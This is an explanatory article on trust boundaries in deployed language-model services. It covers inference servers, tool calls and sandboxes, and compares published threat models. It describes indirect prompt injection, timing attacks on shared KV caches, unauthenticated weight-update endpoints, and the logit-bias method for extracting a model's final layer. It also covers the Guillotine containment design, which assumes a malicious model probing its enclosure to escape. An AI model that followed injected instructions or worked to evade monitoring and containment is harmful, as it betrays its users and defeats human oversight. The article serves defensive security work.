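# Trust boundaries between AI models and their hosting, tool and data infrastructure

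## The parts of a deployed AI system and the boundaries between them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, which does nothing by itself. Other software has to load the weights onto a processor, pass text to the model, collect its output and, increasingly, act on that output by opening a web page, running a program or changing a document. A deployed AI system is the model together with the surrounding software and hardware.

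A deployed AI system seldom belongs to a single organisation. Large models need more engineers and accelerators (processors, mostly GPUs, that do the model's arithmetic quickly) than most organisations can afford, so most people reach a model through a cloud service. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of party to such a service: the provider that hosts the model, the developer who builds an application on it, the end user, the outside sources whose pages and files the application reads, and intermediaries such as resellers. Suppliers of training data and model files are a sixth, less direct kind. Any of these parties may be faulty or hostile. A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between two parties, at least one of which does not trust the other. The easiest way to find these boundaries is to follow a request through the system.

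### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and save the summary in their notes. The request first reaches the application, a program that the developer wrote and runs. It crosses a trust boundary there, because the developer has no reason to trust what a stranger types. The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read in this call: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools the model can ask for, and the user's request.

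The application sends the context over the network to the provider's gateway, which checks the caller's key, limits the rate of requests and bills by the token. Tokens are the short pieces of text, each identified by a number, that a model reads and writes. Each side has reason to doubt the other, since the provider does not know what the caller will send, and the caller hands over private text and is told which model produced the answer and how many tokens it took. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer cannot check either claim from individual outputs.

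The inference server sits behind the gateway, runs the model and answers requests to it. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a widely used open-source server, describes three main kinds of process. An API server process turns the text into tokens and loads any images. An engine core process decides which requests to run at each step and manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate values that lets the model continue a text without recomputing them. A worker process for each GPU loads the weights and does the arithmetic, so a machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes. These processes trust one another completely. When they run on several machines, some of their traffic goes through a PyTorch library that sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere, so vLLM's *Security* page tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. But there is still a trust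 boundary inside the engine, because it handles text from different tenants, the customers who share the server, side by side.

The model cannot open a web page, so it produces more text, in an agreed format that names a tool and an address. The text goes back to the application, and trust changes again because the application is about to act on words that no programmer wrote and no person has read. The application then passes the call to a tool server, a program that offers operations such as fetching pages or writing files. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling external tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lets one host application run several clients and lists clear security boundaries as a design aim, but the official MCP site warns that the protocol opens paths to arbitrary data and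 to code execution.

The tool server may belong to another company, in which case the call to it crosses another trust boundary. The server fetches the page from a site whose owner none of the parties knows. The application then adds the page's text, which deserves the least trust of anything on the route, to the context and sends the context through the gateway again.

If the page contains a long table, the model may write a short Python program to add up the columns. The application runs the program in a code sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The sandbox is also a boundary, because the program is as untrustworthy as the page that prompted it. The model then uses the total to write its summary and makes one more tool call, and the tool server saves the summary in a data store. The store also holds every other user's notes, so those users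 need protection from this one. By the time the final reply arrives, the gateway has handled four requests to answer the user's one.

Trust boundaries depend on who controls each part of the system. If a hospital runs the weights on its own machines, the boundary between customer and provider mostly disappears. If the developer buys access through a reseller, there is a new boundary, and the customer needs extra mechanisms to verify which model the reseller serves.

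### Terms for what lies at a boundary

An interface is the full set of operations, messages and side effects by which one side of a boundary can affect the other. It usually includes more than its documentation describes. For example, any caller who sends text to the gateway gets tokens back and can also measure the delay before each one.

The attack surface is the part of an interface, and of the code behind it, that a hostile party can reach. If the assistant accepts images by web address, a user can make the inference server fetch from an address inside the provider's network, and the image decoder will run on whatever comes back. vLLM lets operators restrict which domains the server can fetch from, and it caps each download at 256 MB by default.

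The size of the attack surface depends on who is attacking. vLLM's optional API key protects only paths with certain prefixes. On the same port, /invocations gives the same use of the model without a key, and /update_weights changes the model's weights without one. The documentation therefore recommends a reverse proxy that forwards only a short list of operations. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* gives much the same advice for another model server, whose endpoints have no access restrictions of their own. Such a proxy stops users on the internet from reaching /update_weights, but it doesn't stop the Python program in the sandbox if the sandbox can connect to the server from behind the proxy. That connection may be possible, because vLLM's demonstration code interpreter runs model-written code in a container without network isolation by default, and the documentation warns that such code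 may reach internal services.

Sandboxes differ in how much the two sides still share. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other processes; vLLM's API server and engine core are two processes. A container, such as the one the demonstration interpreter uses, is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. It still shares the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system that controls the hardware, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into isolated virtual machines. If an operator ran the table-adding program in a virtual machine instead and the program took over the kernel, it would control a kernel that nothing else uses, and it would still have to defeat the hypervisor to reach the rest of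 the machine.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must be correct for a security property to hold, so what it includes depends on the property. If the property is that users cannot read each other's notes, the TCB includes the data store's permission check and the operating system and processor it runs on. It need not include the model. But if the tool server uses a single password for everyone's notes and relies on the model to request the right ones, the model is part of the TCB, and any web page that can influence the model can affect whether the property holds.

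Least privilege, the rule that each part gets only the access its task requires, limits what the model can reach. An operation that saves notes needs permission to add to one user's notes, but not to delete them or read anyone else's. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several users' data at once. An attacker whom the ordinary interface confines to one account may then reach the others through the model.

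### The reference monitor

Each of these boundaries needs a component that enforces it, and the usual standard for such a component is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's work on a US Air Force problem in which people with different security clearances had to share one computer, and many of them wrote their own programs for it. Earlier machines had served one user at a time, which kept jobs apart without help from software. The panel's attacker, the "malicious user", already had legitimate access, so stronger protection against outsiders would not help.

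The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use any data, device or other program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can write the list as a matrix *M*, with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each object (a thing acted on). The entry *M*(*s*, *o*) is the set of rights that subject *s* has over object *o*, and the monitor permits *s* to perform operation *r* on *o* only if *r* is in *M*(*s*, *o*). For the request above, the save operation's entry would be {append} for this user's notes and empty for anybody else's.

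A mechanism that implements this idea must meet three requirements.

1. Nobody can tamper with it. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
2. The system always invokes it. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this with being capable of proof.

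Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the check was not always in force, because programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. GCOS III as a whole did not meet the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and attackers had broken into it repeatedly. In Anderson's view, when a team of hired intruders finds no way in, the security of the system is still unknown.

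AI services fail the same tests. A gateway that checks every key is not always invoked if a second path leads to the inference server. vLLM can load plugins that add operations to the server, and a malicious plugin can replace a core operation without notice, so the documentation counts plugins as part of the trusted code. The model itself is the least suitable guard. A system prompt can forbid the assistant to reveal other people's notes, but other text in the context can undermine that rule. The model that applies the rule is also far larger than GCOS III, with perhaps hundreds of billions of parameters. According to *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), the open model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and people cannot directly understand how they relate to one another.

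Anderson stated that the concept assumes the system has identified its users correctly, the communication lines and the machine room are secure, and the hardware works. A limit that matters more for AI is that the monitor cannot tell what prompted an action. If the web page leads the model to save a false summary in the user's own notes, every entry in the matrix permits the action, because the user's assistant is allowed to write to those notes.

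### What sets AI services apart

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's sentence and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, in which an instruction is the same kind of token as a piece of data. Zhou and colleagues name this as one of three differences between services built on language models and earlier machine-learning services. In an ordinary computer, the operating system can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will then not execute it. Tokens carry no such mark that the model is bound to obey. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above other text, but this produces only a tendency. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the boundary inside the context is the only one on their list with no enforcement point in current models. An attacker can therefore write instructions to the assistant into a web page and hope that it follows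 them, which is called indirect prompt injection.

The model is both something to protect and a possible attacker. Its weights are among the provider's most valuable property, so the provider has to keep outsiders away from them. But nccdavid argues that designers should also treat the model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would deny an attacker, because whoever controls some of its input may control some of its output. Even a misplaced comma can do damage if another program reads the output as comma-separated values. Mickens and colleagues go further and assume that the deployed model is itself malicious and studies its enclosure in order to escape. They propose a design that runs the model on processor cores with no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory and passes all its input and output through other cores that inspect it. Part of this design is hard to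 reconcile with Anderson's third requirement, because they want a formally verified hypervisor, yet the TCB also includes a misbehaviour detector whose workings they don't specify. The application has to check tool calls even if the model isn't malicious, because a hostile page can lead it to emit the same harmful call that a malicious model would.

The remaining difference is that unrelated customers share one runtime. To keep expensive accelerators busy, the inference server processes tokens from many customers in the same batch, and when two requests begin with the same words, it can reuse the cached values from the first for the second. The Air Force faced an earlier version of this problem when two users' programs first shared one computer's memory and only software separated them. On an inference server, a customer can learn something about what another customer wrote without running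 a program there. A request whose opening words are already in the cache returns sooner, so the customer can send guesses and time the replies.

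## Threat models: which party may be hostile to which

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, what the defender wants to protect and what the defender assumes is sound. Different attackers need different access. A customer can time replies to try to guess another customer's prompt without controlling any web page, while the owner of a hostile web page doesn't need an account with the provider. A defence that stops one of these attackers may not stop the other.

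The many threat models in research on AI services contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues observe that work on running models over encrypted data assumes a curious provider, while work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its provider's rules) assumes an honest provider and a malicious user. Work on prompt injection assumes a harmless user and a malicious third party. Their paper places all these attackers on a single map of the service.

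### Five boundaries and six kinds of attacker

This section covers five trust boundaries. The caller boundary separates the provider's interface from anyone who sends it requests. The tenant boundary separates customers who share an inference server. The context boundary separates the developer's instructions, the user's words and third-party content within the text the model reads. The provider boundary separates the customer from the provider and any reseller between them. The supply boundary separates the provider from the suppliers of its training data, model files and software libraries.

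Zhou and colleagues then define six classes of attacker by the access each has. The last column of the table below shows how each class applies to the summarising assistant.

| Attacker | Access | Boundaries crossed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends text and reads replies | Caller, context | A user types a request that overrides the developer's instructions |
| Customisation user | Uploads examples for fine-tuning (further training of the provider's model) | Caller | A developer trains away the model's refusals |
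| Content injector | Controls a page, file, e-mail or tool response that enters the context | Context | The page's owner plants instructions in it |
| Side-channel observer | Times replies from a shared server, or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant, caller | Another customer guesses the system prompt |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and server settings | Provider | A reseller substitutes a cheaper model |
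| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the code that loads them | Supply | A supplier hides a program in a model file |

One party can belong to several classes. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model and also controls the documents the application retrieves is both a customisation user and a content injector.

The map also has six security goals, including confidentiality for the model and the application built on it, and confidentiality for users' data. Behavioural integrity means the model follows the provider's policy and puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. The availability and cost goal is that hostile inputs cannot stall the service or run up an unlimited bill. Accountability means people can trace outputs and models to their origin and audit the model's behaviour.

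The remaining goal, service integrity, is missing from earlier taxonomies, according to Zhou and colleagues, and they define it exactly. For a request *x*, let *M\**(*x*) be the probability distribution over complete replies from the model in the contract, and let *S*(*x*) be the distribution over replies from whatever really serves the request. Service integrity requires, for every *x* in the customer's workload,

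*D*(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ *ε*  and  *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*)).

*D* is a distance measure agreed on by the two sides, and *ε* allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. On the right, *τ*(*x*) is the number of tokens the service consumed, *π* is the published price and *c* is the bill. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overcounts tokens breaks the second. The replies include reasoning tokens that the customer pays for but cannot see, so a provider that pads them also breaks the first condition. Zhou and colleagues add that the model files must not run any code beyond the declared computation.

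The first condition does fail in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who compared replies from 31 endpoints at nine commercial providers in mid-2024 with replies from the weights Meta had released. The distributions differed at 11 endpoints. Such a test cannot show whether a provider was deceitful or careless, but the customer gets the wrong model in both cases.

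### Which attackers researchers have studied

Zhou and colleagues searched four scholarly databases for work up to June 2026 to see where research effort has gone. They found 2,316 records, read 268 papers in full and kept 91, then added 29 by following citations and running targeted searches. Of the resulting 120 studies, 52 present attacks, 18 present measurements or benchmarks, and 50 present defences. The first author classified all of them, and the second independently classified a random 30. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1), ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

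Behavioural integrity accounts for 53 studies (44.2%). Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 16 (13.3%). A study can count towards more than one goal. None of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost, although an attacker can run up charges for someone else.

The provider appears as the attacker in 20 of the 50 defences but in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies, and only two of those six examine providers that misreport what they serve. The corpus includes ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms against the provider. A customer cannot adopt any of them alone, because the provider it distrusts has to run the encrypted protocol, generate the proof or open its hardware to inspection. Customers can deploy six of the 20 defences by themselves. Five of these disguise or withhold sensitive parts of the prompt, and the sixth compares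 samples of the service's output with samples from reference weights.

Researchers also test defences less rigorously than attacks. They tried 64.3% of the attacks and measurements on a production service, compared with 30.0% of the defences. Only 5 of the 20 defences of behavioural integrity underwent a full adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Only one defence in the corpus guards against side-channel observers, and none guards against supply-chain attackers.

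These counts describe a corpus that is not exhaustive and depends on the search terms and the venues that the authors favoured. Recent work is the least complete, with 55 studies from 2024 and only 28 from 2025, because newer papers have had less time to gather citations. Somebody may therefore already have published a second defence against side-channel observers. The authors tried to find every study on the other goals but took only a representative selection of the much larger literature on behavioural integrity, so the true share of behavioural integrity is at least 44.2%. They also left out general cloud and hardware security unrelated to model serving, so engineers may still have tools for a problem where the table of defences shows a gap.

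### Four published threat models compared

A threat model for a particular design must specify who is trusted. In Guillotine, Mickens and colleagues treat the deployed model as the attacker. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers confidential virtual machines, whose hardware is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading their contents. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service on similar hardware and counts Cohere itself among the untrusted parties. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) specifies a layer that checks an assistant's actions before any tool carries them out.

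| Threat model | May be hostile | Trusted | Trusted in part | Excluded or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickens and colleagues | The deployed model | Hypervisor, its special hardware, physical fail-safes, misbehaviour detector | Human administrators, who vote on important decisions | What counts as rogue behaviour |
| NVIDIA | Anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or network | Supplier of the confidential-computing software, authority that releases the model's keys | Platform operator, for availability and correct launch only | Malicious machine image from the model provider, flaws in the inference code, logging by the application, side channels, physical attack, denial of service |
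| Cohere | Cloud provider, Cohere, host operating system, hypervisor, network | Processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, build pipeline, software images, the customer's own computer | None listed | Side channels, deep physical attack, traffic patterns, availability |
| Errico | Model, agent framework, user prompts, tool outputs, documents, the agent's memory | The checking layer and its policies, cryptography, operating system, network, hardware | Tool implementations, human approvers | Poisoned training data, physical attack, flaws inside tools, denial of service against the checking layer |

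NVIDIA's version defines trust most carefully, separating what a party is trusted to do from what it is trusted to access. The platform operator is trusted to keep the machine running but not to access readable weights, keys or memory. The model provider may define which software runs but has no access to the customer's stored data.

In NVIDIA's arrangement, the model provider supplies the contents of the machine image, and a malicious image is out of scope. The hardware would protect a program that leaks the customer's prompts just as it would protect one that doesn't. NVIDIA accepts that demanding customers may want source review, an outside audit or evidence that the image matches its published source. Cohere makes its software images open to audit, which helps if a competent auditor examines them, but some firmware from its hardware and cloud suppliers remains closed. Customers who no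 longer have to trust Cohere still have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. Both documents are vendors' accounts of what their designs should achieve, and neither reports an attempt to break them.

Excluding physical attack from a threat model is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but much less so for a factory or hospital that runs the AI model on its own machines. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that attackers in such places may be able to touch the device.

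Errico's model has a different weak point, the hostile user. It lists user prompts as untrusted, yet its checking layer judges many actions by whether they fit the user's original request. This protects against a hostile web page, because the request did not come from the page, but it adds little if the attacker is the user. The layer still enforces fixed prohibitions, whatever the request.

### How strong the attacker is

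A supply-chain attacker can be a bored programmer or an intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades attackers by their resources, using five categories of operational capacity. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. RAND also defines five security levels, each giving the protection needed against the matching category. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says the range runs from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated operations by nation-states.

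RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each attack was for each of five categories of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weaker categories and above 1 for at least one of the two stronger ones, so only the top levels need to address them. The researchers also adjusted the levels through discussion with the experts.

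*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, renames the original levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. To reach an ISL, an organisation first needs a suitable WSL for the models concerned and then adds further measures. It can aim for different levels, such as WSL4 with ISL2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds protection against insiders and organised cybercrime. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how researchers work and travel, and some of their measures may need government help.

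People outside RAND often write SL5 for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines it as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The word "plausibly" is fair because RAND's scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the two strongest categories than about the weaker ones. They did agree that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

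RAND's levels also cover only theft. The 2024 report excludes poisoned training data and prompt injection that does not lead to code execution. A provider could reach WSL5 and still overcharge its customers, or serve a model that web pages can steer through prompt injection. RAND's 38 attacks do include side channels and physical access, which NVIDIA and Cohere either leave out or list as residual risks for the confidential-computing designs above. An operator who relies on such hardware against a strong attacker will need other protections around it.

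### Why defences may not combine

Some of the threat models in the table cannot be true of the same machine, so the best defences for each boundary cannot always be combined. Guillotine's hypervisor has to be able to read and alter the model's memory to supply the misbehaviour detector with evidence. Cohere treats the hypervisor as a possible attacker and relies on hardware to stop it from reading that memory. An operator who wanted both defences would have to move the monitor inside the protected area, and the customer would then have to trust the monitor with every prompt. Errico's checking layer has a similar problem on a rented machine, because it relies on an operating system and a network that Cohere treats as hostile.

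Other defences can be used together and still leave openings for attack. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four things go wrong in a single application that retrieves documents, adds them to the context and calls a commercial model through an intermediary.

1. Instructions on an attacker's web page enter the context through retrieval, which breaks the context boundary.
2. The application acts on the model's output and sends the context to an address that the attacker controls, so private data escapes.
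3. Another customer on the same inference server recovers the application's system prompt by timing the shared cache, which breaks the tenant boundary.
4. The intermediary switches to a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens, which breaks the provider boundary.

(Zhou and colleagues call this an attack across four boundaries, but they assign a boundary to only three of the steps. They label the second by the goal it violates, the confidentiality of users' data.)

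The developer could defend against the first two steps by having one model write a plan from the user's request alone and a second model read the web page without being able to choose any tools. The page could then no longer change the plan. But this design depends on the plan coming from the model the developer asked for, and all of the model's replies pass through the intermediary, which could return its own plan for the application to carry out. The developer could instead run the model in protected hardware and check the attestation, the signed evidence of which software is running. This would address the swapped model in the fourth step, though not necessarily the token count. It would not protect against the web page, and if the protected server still shared its cache between customers, the timing attack might still work.

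No study in the corpus tests that last case. Only 7 of the 120 studies span more than one layer of the service, and none evaluates how protections at different layers work together. There is evidence that guarantees can fail when a model becomes part of a larger system. For example, a model can satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much its output can reveal about any one training record, while the service as a whole does not, because the filters around the model leak whether a record was in the training data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a security claim should state which layers it covers and which boundaries it assumes.

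### A threat model for the summarising assistant

For a small system such a statement fits on half a page. The developer of the summarising assistant might write the following.

- Assets: every user's saved notes, the text of requests and replies, the system prompt, the password for the tool server, and the developer's bill.
- Attackers: the owner of any web page the assistant reads, a user who types anything at all, and another customer of the provider who times replies. None of them has the resources of a state.
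- Assumptions: the provider runs the contracted model, bills correctly, and neither misuses nor alters the traffic. Its server keeps a separate cache for each customer. The tool server and the sandbox work as designed, and the hardware is sound.
- Exclusions: errors in the summary, poisoned weights, physical attack and denial of service.

The developer encrypts the connection to the provider, and separate caches for each customer prevent one customer from learning about another's prompts by timing responses. The tool server applies least privilege, so a save can only append to the current user's notes. The application fetches only the address that the user supplied, runs model-written code in a sandbox without network access, limits the number of model calls per request and keeps the password out of the context. With these protections, a hostile page can still falsify the summary, but it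 cannot read or delete anyone's notes or send the context to another site.

Now change one assumption. An administrator at the provider has turned hostile and controls the machines that run the model.

If the provider's administrator is hostile, the encrypted connection doesn't keep requests private, because it ends at the provider's gateway, where the administrator can read the system prompt, the requests and the pages. The separate caches don't protect privacy either, since the administrator runs the software that separates them. The developer also can't rely on the model's identity or the token count, and the limit on calls only caps the number of false bills.

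The tool server's permission check and the sandbox still work even though the administrator can replace the model's output with any tool call or program, because the developer had already planned for a model under a stranger's control. The tool server still refuses to read or delete notes, and the sandbox still has no network. But the administrator can insert false notes for every user who makes a request, whereas a hostile page affects only the people who ask for it.

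Confidential computing could restore the privacy of the requests if the encryption ends inside the protected hardware and the application checks the attestation before it sends anything. It would not stop the hostile page. Microsoft notes that such hardware does not constrain what a steered model does through interfaces it is allowed to use. The developer would also have to revise the half page to list the chip makers and the attestation service under its assumptions and side channels under its exclusions.

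## Reducing what can cross a boundary

In the half page, the developer assumes that the tool server and the sandbox work as designed. That assumption is easier to justify for a small interface than for a large one. Every operation that an attacker can call runs code that may contain mistakes. Removing the operation puts those mistakes out of the attacker's reach, including any that nobody has found. It also leaves less to test and prove correct, which is why Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor to be small.

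### How to measure an interface

The simplest measure of what can cross a boundary is the number of operations available through it. A reverse proxy that forwards only a few of vLLM's operations reduces this number, and listing the operations can reveal gaps in coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks an AI agent's tool calls inside the operating system's kernel, counts 59 paths through its system. The check covers 43 of them, and the paper reports six system-call paths that still bypass it. But a count doesn't reflect how much damage each operation can do, and /update_weights can do far more than a request for the server's status.

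Counting operations also misses effects that are not calls. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) attacked confidential virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor by sending them interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work and run a handler. Some handlers change the state of the whole program. By timing the interrupts, the researchers got past the password checks of OpenSSH and sudo on both AMD and Intel hardware.

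The number of lines of code in the TCB is a rough guide to how many mistakes it contains and how hard it would be to verify, but it doesn't account for the hardware underneath. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Core slicing* that processors have become too complex for anyone to reason reliably about isolation within a single core. They add that the firmware behind AMD's confidential virtual machines has had serious vulnerabilities, although it is simpler than a full hypervisor.

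Shared state is anything that one side can alter and the other can observe, such as memory, a cache or the circuits that predict a program's next step. The timing attack on a shared KV cache works through shared state, and counting operations or lines of code would not reveal it. But nobody has a good unit for measuring shared state, and reducing it does not stop one side from openly sending harmful messages.

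Capping the last measure, bits per second, limits how fast secrets can leave, whatever method the attacker uses. This helps protect something large, but it does little to stop a stolen password or an instruction to delete a file, because each fits in a few dozen bytes.

### Guillotine

An ordinary hypervisor and its guests take turns running on the same processor cores, so each core's caches and predictors hold traces of both. A hostile guest can then learn about the hypervisor by timing its own work. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues that treats the deployed model as the attacker, runs the model and the hypervisor on separate, dedicated cores. Each kind of core also has its own memory and caches.

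The model still has to reach the outside world. If it needs a record from a database, the request goes through these steps.

1. The hypervisor has already granted the model a port, a named channel to one particular device, such as a network card. Without the port the model has no way to address the device.
2. The model's software writes the details of the request into a region of memory that both sides can use. Writing to the port's own address in that region sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
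3. The interrupt controller of the hypervisor core limits how many interrupts get through, so that the model cannot paralyse the hypervisor with a flood of them.
4. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the network card itself.
5. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

Many cloud machines let a guest virtual machine communicate directly with part of a network card, which is faster than going through the hypervisor. Guillotine forbids this because the hypervisor has to monitor every exchange.

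Control in the other direction is much broader. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, wipe its caches and cut its power. It can also lock the model core's memory tables so that the model can neither create new executable code nor alter the old. (This would also rule out software that compiles parts of itself while running.)

The separation makes several parts of an ordinary hypervisor unnecessary.

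| Part of an ordinary hypervisor | Why Guillotine can leave it out |
|---|---|
| A second layer of page tables, which controls the memory each guest can use | Model cores have no connection to the hypervisor's memory |
| Virtual interrupts and exceptions | A model core handles its own timer and its own errors |
| A special processor mode that catches sensitive instructions | A model core has no instruction that reaches the hypervisor's state |
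| A scheduler that shares cores between guests | The model keeps the cores it receives and manages them itself |
| Imitation devices | The model asks for real ones through ports |

The shared region and the code that interprets requests remain, and a hostile model would look for mistakes in that code. The hypervisor also has to operate every device itself, so its trusted computing base would need a driver for each one, including the GPU. A large GPU driver would make the hypervisor harder to verify formally.

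The interface can shrink further while the model runs. At the "probation" level, the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs. At the "severed" level, it closes every port but leaves the model cores on for examination. At the "offline" level, everything loses power and the cables physically disconnect. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five.

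This design would be expensive and probably slower. It needs new processors with some cores reserved for supervision, and the model cores can reach the GPUs only through ports. In *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, Edera, a company that sells hypervisors, objects that this could create a severe bottleneck and that the paper proposing the design doesn't address performance. Edera likes the list of parts that an AI hypervisor could omit, but adds that isolation doesn't stop harm through permitted channels, such as a convincing e-mail. Both objections hold despite Edera's commercial interest.

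Guillotine is a 2025 workshop proposal with no prototype or measurements, and nobody appears to have published an implementation since. *Governed MCP* describes it as running on commodity hardware, with custom chips as a later step, but in the original paper the separate cores, memories and control wires all require special silicon. *Airlock* (2026) has the related aim of keeping a supervising program out of reach of the agent it supervises, but it builds on confidential computing.

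The closest thing to evidence comes from a system older than Guillotine, in which Zhou, Shan and colleagues gave each cloud customer whole processor cores, a fixed range of memory and its own share of the devices. Before a customer's software starts, a small loader sets registers that restrict what each core can reach, then locks them until the core resets. The software in the trusted computing base (TCB) came to 4,826 lines. On a small RISC-V board, programs ran as fast as on an undivided machine. On an Intel machine, where the prototype had no security and was used only to measure speed, ordinary virtual machines were 10% slower at graph analysis and had 12% lower database throughput. The extra locking registers increased the size of a small test processor by 3%, and the reset circuits added 1.7%.

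These results suggest that separating cores can add little overhead, but they only partly apply to Guillotine. Core slicing gives each customer direct access to its share of the devices, so it avoids the mediation that worries Edera. Its manager also has no access to the customers' memory, whereas Guillotine's hypervisor must be able to read everything. The board could not reset a single core, so the secure version had to reboot the whole machine to reassign one. Separated cores also still share a power supply and memory bus, and attackers have used both as side channels.

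### An interface trimmed after an attack

Commercial interfaces to hosted models have often let customers send and receive more than text. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some providers returned the logarithms of the highest few probabilities (log-probabilities). They also let callers add a number, the logit bias, to the scores of tokens they selected, which helps developers who want output in a fixed format.

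Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the two features together leaked part of the weights. For a prompt *p*, the earlier layers of a model produce a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*). The last layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

*z*(*p*) = *W* *g*(*p*).

The result *z*(*p*) is the list of logits. Whatever prompt the attacker tries, this list is a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. In large models, *h* is typically several thousand and *l* is tens of thousands or more. An attacker who could see whole lists would proceed as follows.

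1. Collect the logits for more than *h* random prompts and make them the columns of a matrix *Q*.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition *Q* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which splits *Q* into independent directions and gives the size of each. The number of directions whose size is more than rounding error is *h*, the width of the model.
3. Take the product *U*Σ, which equals *WG* for some unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. This is the last layer, apart from a change of coordinates.

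No provider showed whole lists. A typical interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, and this is where the logit bias came in. Let *R* be the most likely token. If the caller adds a large bias *B* to some other token *i*, that token enters the top five. The caller then sees both log-probabilities, *y*ᵣ and *y*ᵢ. Each is a logit minus the same normalising term, which cancels out:

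*z*ᵣ − *z*ᵢ = *y*ᵣ − *y*ᵢ + *B*.

Each query can raise four tokens in this way, so covering a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 12,500 queries per prompt. For a model with a width of 1,024, the attacker needs about 13 million queries in all, each only a few tokens long.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of its ada model for $4 and of babbage for $12, and OpenAI confirmed the models' widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. The recovered layer has no immediate practical use, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Still, this was the first precise extraction of weights from a production language model through its public interface. Counting the interface's operations would not have revealed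 the risk, because the attack used one ordinary operation and two of its optional settings.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The paper says these changes resemble its own suggestions but doesn't say what the changes were. One suggestion is to reject any request that uses both log-probabilities and a logit bias, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Another is to replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but also some legitimate uses. A provider could also add noise to the logits, which would make the model somewhat less useful.

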